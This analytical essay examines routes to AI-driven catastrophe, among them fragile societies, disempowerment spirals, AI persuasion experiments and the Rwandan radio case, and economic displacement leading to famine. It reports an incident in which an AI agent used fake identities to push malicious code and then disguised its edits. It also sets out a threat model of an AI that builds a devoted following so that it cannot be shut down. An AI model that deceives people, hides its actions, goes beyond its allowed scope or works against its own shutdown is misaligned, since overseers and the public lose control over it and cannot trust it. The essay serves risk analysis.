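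Kasirzadeh's definition requires only "a triggering event", which may be modest. A failed harvest, a pandemic or a bank run would fit it equally well in place of the grid. The definition therefore doesn't support reading the scenario as evidence that even a non-physical route must end at an endpoint.

The attack in her story is large, though. It cuts off billions of people, compared with about 100 million in the blackout that GovAI described, and might devastate a healthy society too. Because the story combines this attack with decades of decline, it cannot show how much each contributes to the collapse. To find out, one would have to compare it with two other scenarios: the same attack on a healthy society, and a small shock to the society of 2040. If the healthy society also collapsed, the decline would add little to the explanation, and if the small shock were enough, the grid attack would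 add little. Kasirzadeh offers the story as a thought experiment and calls for computer simulations of how such disruptions interact.

Suppose that she is right about fragility and that any of five triggers would make such a society collapse, each with an independent 2% chance of occurring in a given year. The chance of collapse is then about 9.6% a year. An invulnerable grid removes one trigger and lowers the chance to 7.8%, which extends the average wait from about ten years to about thirteen. The extra years are worth having if society uses them to recover, but they only postpone the collapse if it keeps weakening. These figures apply only if the triggers occur by chance. A determined attacker who found the grid secure might turn to one of the other four, which would make the benefit even smaller.

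Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or permanent ruin. She answers that the modern world is far more closely connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast but much weaker evidence that it is permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. Her reply still suggests that the grid is more than an arbitrary trigger. Because so many other services depend on electricity, the grid is also one of the connections through which other trouble spreads.

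Other events could replace a grid failure as the trigger for a crisis, but a grid failure may be much harder to replace as a link further along the route. If a pandemic tipped the society of 2040 into crisis, a working electricity supply would keep hospitals and telephones running while people organised a response. This favours measures that keep the power on or restore it quickly, whatever the cause of the failure, over measures that only keep hackers out, since the next crisis might not involve hackers.

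The other objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that nobody can track so many small effects well enough to predict a collapse. She regards the complexity as an advantage because it directs attention to monitoring. She wants separate bodies to watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. But she acknowledges that researchers lack reliable signs that a society is close to a tipping point. Without them, nobody can say whether a given trigger would cause a bad year or an irreversible collapse.

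### Threats that weaken the response to them

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a society grows weak and then something breaks it. *Disempowerment spirals* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes how the same threat can do both. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a threat reduces people's capacity to respond to it, which lets it grow and reduce that capacity further. The paper's example is a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, and each success makes the next one easier, so they never have to defeat the whole police force at once.

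The paper divides response capacity into three parts. *Reasoning capacity* is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do, *implementation capacity* is the ability to do it, and *coordination capacity* is the ability of a group to act together. An AI system that fed false reports to an intelligence service would damage reasoning capacity, and one that set political factions against each other would damage coordination capacity. The damage usually makes people less able to deal with other threats too, just as HIV leaves patients vulnerable to infections that would otherwise be minor.

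Persuasion and capture can work this way, by removing the people who would have noticed the danger and stopped it. At some point the spiral passes a *critical threshold*, after which those affected can no longer bring it under control without outside help, even though they may still have considerable power. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt conclude that "endgames" matter less than they appear to, and that society should put more effort into noticing and containing problems early.

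This conclusion complicates a method that begins with the last links. Suppose an AI system has already corrupted a country's intelligence reports, divided its parliament and placed obedient officers in command, and then uses the army to stay in power. The army is an endpoint, and the route might fail without it. But by the time the soldiers move, there may be nobody left who could keep the army out of the system's control. Answering the four questions can show that an asset is necessary without showing that anyone could still protect it in time. Anyone tracing a route should therefore also identify the last link at which people could still intervene and had a reason to. Protection that depends on a human decision after that link, such as an officer refusing an order, deserves little confidence.

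Douglas and Cotton-Barratt make a suggestive case for spirals, but they say they have no tight argument that most existential risk takes this form. They find it easier to imagine humanity losing power more or less continuously than all at once, but what is easy to imagine may not be likely. An engineered pandemic could do most of its damage before any long spiral had begun. They also accept that a threshold is usually impossible to pinpoint, so an instruction to act before it sets no deadline.

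People also rely on some endpoints to respond to a crisis. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt note that losing telecommunications would impair reasoning, implementation and coordination at once, because people could not learn what was happening, send instructions or agree on a plan. For telephone networks and power grids, the test of necessity should therefore cover both whether their failure would do the final damage and what people could still find out, decide and do if these systems failed early in a crisis with some other cause.

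## Judging the persuasion route

A persuaded person can use only what is within reach. A president may be able to order a missile launch, but a shop assistant who believes the same false warning cannot. The persuasion route therefore has no single endpoint, and whether it needs one at all depends on who changes their mind. Four cases cover most accounts:

- an official who can lawfully use a dangerous asset
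- a worker who can open one to somebody else
- a crowd that can do harm with ordinary tools
- a public that willingly gives up control

The four questions for testing an endpoint have different answers in each case.

| Who changes their mind | Would the outcome follow without the endpoint? | Who operates it at the end? | How many other means would do? | Attack or supply failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
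| Official | No | Its lawful controller | Few | Attack, through authorised misuse |
| Worker | No | Usually an outsider whom the worker lets in | Many | Attack |
| Crowd | No in principle, but nobody can remove every tool | The tools' owners | Almost any number | Usually an attack |
| Public | Yes, if the outcome is permanent disempowerment | Nobody | Does not arise | Neither |

The harm an AI system could cause by persuading an official depends heavily on a physical endpoint, but keeping intruders out of that endpoint does nothing to prevent the harm. The same is true of the deceived officials in the RAND team's analysis of nuclear launches. Few people can order anything so destructive, so an AI system that failed to convince one of them would have few others to try and would have to start again with each.

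Hardening helps more against the persuaded worker. She can only let the attacker into her part of the system, and the attacker still has to get from there to a part that matters. Her employer can limit her access, whatever she believes. But a large company has thousands of employees who can each let the attacker in somewhere, so the attacker can keep trying.

When AI persuades a crowd to commit violence, the harm still ends in physical endpoints, but knowing this is of little practical use. A massacre would be harder without kitchen knives or petrol, but no defender can guard every knife and can. Crowds can also do harm by refusing to act. If millions of people turn down a vaccine, the doses stay in working refrigerators, and the result resembles a supply failure more than an attack.

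A public that gives up control needs no endpoint, whether people vote for the arrangement, buy it or simply get used to it.

### What AI persuasion has achieved in experiments

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which humans and AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

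| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, against the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen their own topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Later, 43 of them returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

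The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell the two apart. This matters for the official's case because the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, more than a leader could check in a quarter of an hour.

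In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 rerated the policies, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

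Studies over shorter periods found more persistence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgements that lasted at least two weeks. This result deserves less weight because the follow-up compared only about 45 people and narrowly reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers.

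How much this fading matters depends on how long people have to stay convinced. An official has to believe a false warning only until the order has gone out. A crowd may have to stay convinced for weeks, and a public that gives up control would have to stay convinced until it could no longer reverse the decision. An effect of 1.9 points after ten months is weak support for that last possibility. However, people can talk to chatbots every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

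### How far a donation is from a launch order

Changed opinions matter here only if people act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested whether talking to an AI system makes people more likely to sign a real petition, with 14,779 British adults and eight petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversation raised the share who signed, with their own name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

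The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, or almost zero, across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures. The AI beat the debaters at changing opinions, so that result is a poor guide to how well it could get people to do things.

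In the petition experiments, most of the people AI persuaded to sign already supported the cause. If this holds more widely, an AI adviser would be most dangerous when advising a leader who already wanted to strike, and propaganda would be most dangerous among people who already hated the group it targeted.

Persuading someone to give a signature or a pound is very different from persuading a leader to order a nuclear launch. The researchers had just given the participants the money they donated, the charity was respectable, and they would have lost almost nothing by making a mistake. A leader who orders a launch risks the lives of his own people, and he usually has advisers who can argue against it, whereas nobody argued the other side in the experiments. The researchers had also paid the participants to take part in the conversation, but a president can end it.

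The experiments may understate the danger in one respect, though. They tested whether AI could win people over to a policy or a cause, but a false warning deceives someone about the facts. A leader who thinks enemy missiles are already in the air may order a launch without changing his values. For this case, the participants' difficulty in recognising false claims is more worrying than their generosity. It is uncertain how far that finding applies to an official with intelligence staff and other sources of information.

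No ethical experiment could test whether AI can talk people into mass killing, so evidence about more harmful acts has to come from incidents and history.

### A maintainer who refused malicious code

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to persuade a stranger to approve malicious software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also funded the experiments with debaters, was testing the hacking skills of several AI models. It had given the models open internet access and switched off their developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

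In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, where the code is public and outsiders can propose changes. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

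In the worker's case, the agent used persuasion to reach a technical target, and any damage would have come from the code running on other people's computers. Technical protection could therefore have helped even if the maintainer had said yes. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. Routinely opening unfamiliar code that way would also protect people whom an agent had convinced.

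AISI wrote that in several cases the outcome depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists drew a similar lesson and warned against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement.

One refusal is not enough to estimate how often people would refuse. Suppose one maintainer in a thousand would approve such code, and an agent approaches 2,000 of them. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A head of government who was equally easy to persuade would have only a 0.1% chance of giving way. Persuasion is therefore more likely to succeed when any one of many workers will do than when the attacker needs a particular official. The 86% estimate is pessimistic, because a public challenge like the one in July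 would put other maintainers on their guard.

AISI urges caution. The test conditions were unusually permissive, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to treat the task as impossible unless it went beyond its intended scope. AISI also could not establish how far the agent took the situation for fiction, though the messages the maintainer received were real. The incident shows that an AI agent can attempt this kind of deception without being told to, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

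### Radio and killing in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide of 1994 is a test of the crowd case, because many ordinary civilians took part after hearing propaganda. Soldiers, militias and civilians killed between 500,000 and one million people in about a hundred days, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, founded by extremists from the Hutu majority, called for the extermination of the Tutsi.

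Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used the country's hills to separate the station's effect from other causes of violence. A hill between a village and a transmitter blocks the signal, and whether one happens to stand there should have little to do with local politics. He calculated what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM and compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative area. As a measure of participation, he used the number of people prosecuted in each village after the genocide. In simplified form, his model was:

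log(prosecutions) = β × (share of the village with reception) + controls + commune effect

The controls included distance from the transmitter and altitude. The estimate of β was about 0.5, so full reception raised prosecutions by 62–69% compared with no reception. Most villages had little or no reception, so the national effect was much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants, roughly 10% of the total, to RTLM. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no such effect, which suggests that RTLM's content mattered rather than radio reception itself.

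Much of the effect seems to have passed from person to person. Of about 22,000 additional participants in militia violence, 6,000 resulted from reception in their own village and 16,000 from reception in nearby villages.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, Straus argues that radio played a much smaller part than people commonly believe. He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Asked whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% of those who answered said no, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after someone approached them in person, usually an official, a local notable or a group of violent men. Their denials carry some weight because they had a motive to blame the radio, although many blamed the authorities instead.

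Straus also found a problem with timing, since most of the killing happened in April but the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date mainly from mid-May onwards. This evidence is weaker than the survey, because only four of the 34 surviving transcripts he analysed are known to come from April.

A later re-analysis, Danning's *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), challenged the 10% estimate. Danning objected that radio reception does not show that anyone was listening. Several similar studies in other countries had confirmed with surveys or subscription records that better reception meant a larger audience, but Yanagizawa-Drott had no such data. Danning also found that adding radio reception to the model did not improve its predictions for villages left out of the calculation. This lowers confidence in the estimate but does not refute it, because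 a modest effect can be real yet too small to improve predictions when many other things influence violence.

Even the power of the transmitter on Mount Muhe is uncertain. Yanagizawa-Drott puts it at 1,000 watts, but a technician whose court testimony Straus cites described the transmitter as weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital. If the technician was right, far fewer villages could have heard the station.

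The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, a post on the political science blog Good Authority, notes that Straus mainly claims that radio mattered only within a wider context of violence, and that an estimate of the station's average effect cannot disprove this. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the spread between villages to the broadcasts persuading a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. Straus likewise found that radio encouraged some of the most violent perpetrators. On either account, radio contributed to the genocide, but most participants would probably have taken part without it.

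There was little to harden at the end of this route. The civilians who took part killed mainly with machetes and clubs, and nobody could have locked up every machete in a farming country. Militias often had better weapons and probably did most of the killing. Restricting their arms might have saved many lives, but they too could have used machetes.

The concentrated asset was the station, which had only two transmitters. Like the bank's computers in the theft route, the transmitters were an earlier link rather than an endpoint, but someone could have jammed them or switched them off. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right, silencing the station would have kept about 51,000 people from taking part, including more than a quarter of those prosecuted for militia violence. That would have been well worth doing, even though about 90% of the participants would still have taken part.

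RTLM also had a government behind it, which a persuasive chatbot would lack. Its broadcasts made clear that the authorities would not punish people for killing Tutsi, and threatened Hutu who refused to join in. The threat was credible because soldiers and militias killed thousands of moderate Hutu. An AI system without influence over a state could make the same promises and threats, but listeners would have much less reason to believe them. Inciting a crowd to violence may therefore depend on institutional capture, and on the obedience that gives a state its power.

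In another respect, AI might be more dangerous than radio. If personal recruitment mattered most, AI comes closer to it than a broadcast does because it can hold a separate conversation with every listener, although a text message is much easier to ignore than armed men at the door. Defenders would then have to look for the equivalent of the transmitter among the messaging platforms and the companies that run the models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms can restrict access by checking who their users are, and developers can decide which positions their models will generate arguments for.

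The genocide killed at most a million people, a tenth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe. Crowds with household tools could kill 10 million only if similar killing happened in several countries or in a much larger one, and they could hardly cause extinction.

### Whether persuasion is enough for a takeover

In Rwanda, the persuaded crowd served a human government. A persuaded crowd could also serve an AI system. According to one argument about AI takeover, persuaded humans could supply all the force. Human soldiers would fight, engineers would build the weapons, and managers would handle the money. From outside, it would look like one group of people conquering the rest, but the AI system would have chosen the group's goals.

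In a second version of the argument, people use persuasive AI on themselves to become firmer believers in an ideology they already hold, and their faction grows and takes power. The AI has no goals of its own, but this would still count as an AI takeover in a loose sense, since the tool would have helped fix the goals that the faction imposed on everyone else. The petition experiments fit this version better than the first, because AI was most effective at getting people to act on what they already supported. The fading of persuasive effects is also less of an obstacle if the believers keep using the tool.

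In this argument, the AI system needs only persuasion and never has to break into anything or build a robot. The conquest would still need weapons, so the route has physical endpoints, but using them would be authorised misuse, which better locks do not stop. Reducing the number of weapons of mass destruction, which Vermeer recommends for other reasons, would help because persuaded officers would have fewer to use.

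*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* treats persuasion as preparation for taking physical power. It describes an AI system that can plan far ahead and influence large numbers of people, but cannot yet seize infrastructure without a serious risk that humans will notice and shut it down. Such a system would do better to build a movement first. Some followers would revere it, others would value the prosperity it brought, and a few would see through it but join because resistance seemed hopeless. Once enough people opposed a shutdown, politicians would find it hard to order one, and the system could pursue physical power with less risk.

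The essay presents its argument as very uncertain and accepts several objections. The strategy makes sense only if AI stays at this intermediate level of ability for a long time, because a system that could safely seize infrastructure would not need to wait. It also depends on there being something close to a single leading AI. If there were many capable systems, one would probably try a faster route, and rival persuaders might cancel out some of one another's influence.

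The experiments support one part of the argument, that AI systems can change people's political views. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. That is a large short-term effect on ordinary political questions. A movement to protect an AI system from shutdown would need people to keep their new views for years while opponents argued against them, which none of the experiments tested.

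The two arguments have different consequences for hardening. If persuaded humans supply all the force, protection against outsiders is largely irrelevant. In the cocoon argument, secure infrastructure still matters because the difficulty of seizing it forces the AI system to wait. Hardening could prolong that wait, but it would also give the system a stronger reason to influence public opinion in the meantime. If its supporters eventually included the people who run the infrastructure, they could let it in. The extra time is therefore useful mainly if people use it to keep a shutdown politically and practically possible.

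## Judging the economic displacement route

The displacement route can begin without anyone believing anything false. A firm replaces its accountants with an AI system because the system costs less, and its competitors do the same. The accountants lose their wages. They also lose bargaining power, because their employer no longer needs their work and the government no longer collects income tax from them.

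Kulveit and colleagues build their argument about gradual disempowerment on this loss of bargaining power. It has six steps:

1. The economy, the state and culture currently produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because none of them can run without human work and thought.
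3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some existing incentives already reward harm to people, and AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, the owners of AI can use their wealth to shape laws, and the laws can then protect their wealth.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

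The second step is the least familiar. A government has a reason to maintain schools and hospitals even if its ministers care little about the public, because letting them decay would soon leave it with fewer skilled workers to tax. If most revenue came from taxing AI companies, that reason would disappear. Rulers would also no longer need willing soldiers and police if machines could replace them.

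Oil-dependent states give some idea of what might follow. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares a future AI economy with these *rentier states*, which earn most of their income from resources and little from their citizens' work. It says that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil money to pay for public jobs, healthcare and subsidies. Their citizens are mostly well fed but have little say in government. Venezuela shows that a rentier state can also fail to feed its people. Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. This supports the paper's advice to pass the tax while governments still depend on their citizens.

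### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people control a shrinking share of the economy but may still become richer. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer reliably get what they need to live.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, all of which goes to people. AI expands the economy to 10,000 units, of which people receive 5%. Their income has risen from 100 to 500, but they are relatively disempowered because they direct only 5% of all spending. Now suppose the firms controlling the other 95% want the same land and electricity that farms use, and the price of food rises twentyfold. People's 500 units buy only as much food as 25 did before, so they can afford a quarter as much food as they could when they earned 100.

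Land shows how this could happen. If a hectare feeds five people and its farmer pays $500 a year in rent, the rent adds $100 to each person's annual food bill. If a company offers $20,000 for the same hectare to put up solar panels for a data centre, those five people would have to pay $4,000 each to keep it as farmland. The company bids more because it has a more profitable use for the land, and it has no wish to starve anyone.

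According to trade theory, even someone who is worse than a machine at every task can usually earn something by doing what she is least bad at. But her earnings may not be enough to live on. If her day's work is worth $2 and a day's food costs $3, she can't afford enough food even with a job.

The paper's other mechanism works through the supply chains for food, medicine and clean water, which firms maintain because human customers pay for them. If those customers become a tiny part of the market, firms may stop making the fertiliser, pump parts or drugs that only people need. People could then have the money for these goods but find nobody selling them, as can happen to the owner of an old car when the manufacturer stops making spare parts. This mechanism seems slower and easier to reverse than the one involving land prices, because a shortage gives firms a reason to restart production if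 customers can pay enough.

Both mechanisms are supply failures, so protecting the grid against hackers would not help a household that had been outbid for electricity. A law that reserved some electricity and farmland for human use would help, but it would have to bind companies that were otherwise entitled to buy that electricity and farmland.

### The production web

Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms more than events. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had already told a fuller story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). At first, software helps managers make profitable decisions. It works so well that companies let it manage their staff, and companies that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and utilities, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing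 from outside. Most of the companies' human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

For a while people do very well, since the web sells them plentiful goods at low prices. Nobody can stop it in court, because competition law in the story looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are paying less than ever. The companies stop using human banks because they are too slow, so regulators lose the payment records that would have shown what was going on. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, the facilities are "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs". The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, until nobody can survive.

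Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep pace and governments that demand detailed reports. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more than competitors drives events in every version, whoever takes each step. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one person.

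The story is a thought experiment, and its last step is the weakest. Oxygen makes up about a fifth of the atmosphere, and burning all known reserves of fossil fuel would barely change that. Losing farmland and fresh water is easier to imagine, though exhausting them everywhere would take an enormous industry operating for a long time without anyone intervening.

If the story is right, hardening could make matters worse. The web runs on power stations, factories and computer networks, and their defences would keep out people trying to shut them down. In the version where the banks adapt, governments could close the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. That would be even harder if a utility had made its control systems impossible to seize. Whether hardening is good therefore depends on whether the rightful operator still acts in people's interests.

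### Whether AI that serves its users would prevent this

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper that such a failure is implausible if developers can align individual AI systems with their users, so that each system does what its user wants, with little loss of performance. An investor with such a system could ask it where the economy was heading and have it look after her interests. Her system would be as clever as her competitors' systems, so she would not need to be.

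*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, gives an economic version of this objection. When wages disappear, that income goes by default to whoever owns the companies and computers. Even if AI systems earned wages, firms could quickly build more computers to run more of them, and competition would push those wages down towards the cost of running the machines. Governments could also tax the systems' income at more than 50% and give the money to people. The author accepts that this points to a severe concentration of wealth, but a few people would still be in charge. He or she guesses that everyone losing power despite AI being aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

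This objection answers the extinction version of the argument better than the famine version. It weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose control. But for a person with no property and no wage, it makes little difference whether the farm belongs to an AI-run company or to a billionaire whose AI serves him faithfully. In both cases, she eats only if the owner chooses to feed her or someone forces the owner to.

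Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with its user is not enough, because users would still compete with each other. If the investor asks her AI whether to slow down automation for the good of society, it may truthfully answer that slowing down alone would cost her money and change nothing, since her competitors would carry on. They could all get equally honest advice and still end up with a result none of them wanted. Critch likewise argues that aligning or shutting down one system at a time may not be enough.

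The strength of this reply depends on how many parties would have to agree. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a small number of states and companies lead in AI, that they deal with one another repeatedly, and that AI could help them negotiate. A few dozen well-informed people should be able to avoid a disaster that would ruin them too. The notes also describe a scenario where coordination fails, with about twenty leading AI developers and hundreds of firms adapting their models. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and many come to believe that AI systems deserve to keep what they earn. The minority who still want honest advice control less and less of the economy. This scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time. According to the notes, that probably would not last, because developers would have millions of AI systems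 working to fix the misalignment.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form of company for AI agents, argues that governments could tax those companies' gains and redistribute the money to people who have lost their jobs. It adds that taxes might discourage work less among AI systems than among people, since an AI may have no leisure to prefer. Other kinds of disempowerment would need political remedies, and people would still be able to vote and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. A benefit can replace a wage only as long as the government keeps paying it, and the same automation has removed part of the government's reason to pay.

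Pensioners are evidence that people can keep political influence without working. Most of them do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and workers' taxes pay for much of what they receive. No country has tried to support nearly its whole population this way.

According to the notes, gradual problems leave time to understand and correct them, unlike a sudden takeover. This is true only while people can still act on what they learn, and a disempowerment spiral takes away that ability. A government that introduced a large tax on AI income when 10% of workers had lost their jobs would be in a much stronger position than one that waited until 90% had. Someone discussing Kulveit and colleagues' paper asked for more concrete scenarios and more evidence, citing the rentier states as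 one of the few examples. The request seems fair, because the mechanisms are coherent but nobody has shown how strong they are.

### Famine without a failed harvest

The historical evidence is better on a narrower question, whether people can starve for lack of income while there is food nearby. Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, argued that they can and often have. He defined starvation as some people not having enough food to eat, which he distinguished from there not being enough food.

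Sen analysed famine through *entitlements*, the ways a society's rules allow a person to obtain things. For example, someone might own a loaf because he bought it with money from selling an umbrella he made himself. A person's *exchange entitlement* is everything he could get in return for what he owns, including his ability to work. It depends on whether he can find a job and at what wage, what his other property would fetch, what food costs, and what he receives in benefits and pays in tax. If his exchange entitlement doesn't include enough food, he starves unless someone gives him some.

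A hypothetical farm labourer earns 100 rupees a day, and her family needs 2 kg of rice a day. Rice costs 25 rupees a kilo, so she can buy 4 kg. Then a new machine reduces her wage to 60 rupees, while better-paid workers in the nearby city buy more rice and push the price up to 40. She can now afford only 1.5 kg, and her family goes hungry although the harvest is the same as the year before. Neither change alone would have left them short, because her new wage would have bought 2.4 kg at the old price, and her old wage would have bought 2.5 kg at the new price.

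AI displacement would affect the same link in the chain, because for most people labour is the only thing they own that is worth much. Sen's comparison of two kinds of farm worker also suggests how to protect them. A sharecropper is paid with part of the crop, which he can eat, while a labourer on a fixed money wage depends on the price of food and may be worse off in a famine even if he keeps his job. A fixed basic income would leave people in the labourer's position if AI companies pushed up the price of land and energy. Payments that rose with the price of food, or a guaranteed ration, would put them closer to the sharecropper's position.

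Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people. He estimated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But the price of rice rose from 13–14 rupees a maund (about 37 kg) in December 1942 to 37 rupees by the following August. Workers in Calcutta's war industries could still afford it, but rural labourers and fishermen could not.

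Historians still disagree about whether Bengal had enough rice in 1943. Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, notes that a normal harvest of about 9 million tons gave the equivalent of less than 2,000 calories a day for an adult man, so Bengal had almost no margin. In February 1943 the province's agriculture minister put the 1942/43 crop at 6.9 million tons and the amount people needed at 9.3 million. For months, officials in London and Delhi blamed hoarding, but after a search the governor reported only 100,000 tons in large stocks, about 1% of a year's needs. Bowbrick (2026), in *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi's Paper*, rejects the suggestion that his long quarrel with Sen is only about words. Sen defended his production data against critics in The New York Review of Books.

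If the critics are right, Bengal is a poor example of famine with a normal food supply, although income still helped decide who died. Sen pointed out that even a real shortage kills by raising food prices beyond what the poorest can pay. Ó Gráda's account also includes causes that might be absent from an AI economy. Japan had conquered Burma and cut off its rice. British officials had destroyed or confiscated boats that might have helped an invading army, which ruined fishermen and made transport more expensive. The war cabinet in London then refused to divert enough ships to bring in grain. These were decisions by people with the authority to make them, and sending more ships would have saved many lives whatever the size of the harvest.

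A rich country today has a much larger margin than Bengal had, and Sen explained that unemployment in rich countries doesn't lead to famine because social security gives people an income. Without it, people who have been out of work for a long time would have little to exchange for food, however high the country's average wealth. He also argued that famine is unlikely in a democracy with a free press, since governments that let voters starve expect to lose office. Ó Gráda cites research on Indian states that supports this. AI displacement would lead to famine in a rich democracy only if benefits and elections both failed. Poor countries with weak safety nets are more exposed, particularly if they lose export jobs to AI systems whose profits go abroad, where their governments cannot tax them.

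### What job loss does to death rates

Losing a job can shorten a life even where nobody goes hungry. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, followed men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held, steady jobs in mass layoffs in the 1970s and 1980s. A firm that dismisses hundreds of people is less likely to be picking out those who are already ill, which makes it easier to attribute later deaths to the job loss. In the year after the layoff, the men's death rate was 50–100% higher than expected. The gap shrank with time but was still 10–15% twenty years later. If the increase lasted for the rest of his life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier.

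Studies of whole populations suggest the opposite. Ruhm (2000), in *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?*, compared American states over two decades and found that when unemployment rose by one percentage point, total deaths fell by about 0.5%. Fatal road accidents fell, but suicides rose. He later found that the relationship had weakened in more recent data. However, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2024), in *Lives vs. Livelihoods*, compared areas by how hard the 2007–2009 recession hit them and found a drop of almost the same size. The lower death rates lasted at least ten years, and cleaner air was an important reason.

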